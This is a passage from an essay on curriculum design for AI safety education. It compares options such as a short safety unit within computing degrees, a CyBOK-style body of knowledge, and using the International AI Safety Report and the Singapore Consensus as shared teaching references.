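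Public funders have shown some interest. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) came out of a February 2025 meeting that Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania organized and several National Science Foundation staff attended. But according to the publication Transformer, federal agencies still have little interest in alignment research. If a private donor paid for the syllabus instead, critics would have an obvious reason to distrust it.

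Students are interested. Applications to MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that "Academia is not hurting for students". This is evidence of demand for training, but it doesn't show how many jobs are available.

Some parts of the subject would be difficult to examine. A lecturer can mark a proof about learning from human preferences as right or wrong, but nobody can yet do the same for an answer on whether current safeguards will work on much more capable systems. According to the Fields Institute course description, many foundational questions are still open, which makes the field "unusually accessible to new contributions". That appeals to a doctoral student looking for a project. An examiner could still test how well students weigh the evidence on an open question,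 as Henderson's debates at Princeton did.

In 1968 teachers needed a discrete structures textbook that did not exist, and the ACM's outline helped create a market for one. AI safety already has Hendrycks's textbook, which is free to read online and available in print from Taylor & Francis. An agreed syllabus is therefore less urgent as a guide for authors, and publishers might earn little from a course whose students can read a free book.

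### Safety units inside other degrees

A committee could add a compulsory safety unit to computer science and AI degrees instead of writing a separate syllabus. This would reach the students who will build AI systems but would never choose a course on the dangers of AI. It would also suit Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wish for people who work on different harms to learn from one another.

ABET's criteria for AI degrees already have a place for such a unit, under "secure, ethical, and responsible AI". A short published unit could show departments what reasonable coverage of that topic looks like. Six hours would be enough to cover three problems: a badly chosen objective, an attack on a model, and a test that gives misleading results. Students could then find each problem in a model they had trained.

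Departments might neglect the unit, as many do with ethics. That would be harder if the unit were part of the machine learning course and had its own graded assignment than if it were spread across the degree. Muzny and colleagues also cite Holland-Minkley and others, who argue that no model curriculum can suit all computing programmes, so programmes need a process for adapting guidelines. A six-hour unit is much easier to adapt than a full course. It would give every student a few shared ideas, but it could not define a research field.

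### A body of knowledge without courses

A body of knowledge would suit a field whose researchers disagree about its boundaries, because a reference work can be much longer than a course. It could include chapters on power-seeking and on workplace surveillance without requiring anyone to study both. Britain's CyBOK, with its long chapters by specialists, is a better model than SWEBOK, whose authors tried to describe accepted practice. Each chapter could separate what researchers have shown from what they dispute, and its authors could revise it without waiting for changes to the other chapters.

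Part of the index already exists. Besides the 116 categories of risk, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed 149 kinds of remedy, 70 for safety and 79 for ethics. They designed these lists to sort papers, so a committee would need to merge overlapping entries and ask other researchers what was missing. It could start with the categories that also fitted papers from the other community.

A list of topics would not help a new lecturer much, as the ACM found in 1991. Dziallas and Fincher argue that curriculum documents work best when they combine broad ideas with real classroom examples and avoid the vague language in between. A chapter on evaluation could explain why a test might mislead and then print an assignment from a course that taught this well. A document like this would describe the field as a whole better than the alternatives, but someone would have to pay dozens of specialists to write and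 update it.

### Consensus reports

Governments have already paid for something similar to an agreed syllabus. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the evidence on the abilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain asked for the series of reports. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts who wrote the report had full control of its contents.

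The *International AI Safety Report* has involved a much wider range of people than any AI safety course. Senior advisers to the 2026 edition included the economist Daron Acemoglu, the sociologist Alondra Nelson and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned of catastrophe. Reviewers of the first edition, published in 2025, included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, along with civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute.

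These experts could agree on a text partly because of what it left out. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that the 2026 report makes no specific policy recommendations and concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems. A lecturer using it would probably need other readings on older problems, such as biased decisions. The experts also acknowledged uncertainty. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes them as saying that benchmark results cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

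The series also keeps up with research better than a curriculum could. According to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), the organizers added shorter updates because the field was moving too fast for one report a year. They published two full reports and two updates between January 2025 and February 2026, while the ACM has usually taken about ten years to revise its curriculum.

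A consensus report summarizes for officials what the evidence supports, but it isn't a syllabus, because it has no exercises or order of study for beginners. Teachers could use it as a shared reference, for instance by asking students to choose one claim, read the studies behind it and decide whether they justify its wording.

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which grew out of an April 2025 conference in Singapore, looks more like a course outline. It divides technical research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use. The participants came from several countries, including the United States and China, and looked for research that even rivals would want to share. A lecturer could organize a term's teaching under these three headings. But the document lists research that still needs to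 be done, so the lecturer would have to find enough finished work to teach under each heading.
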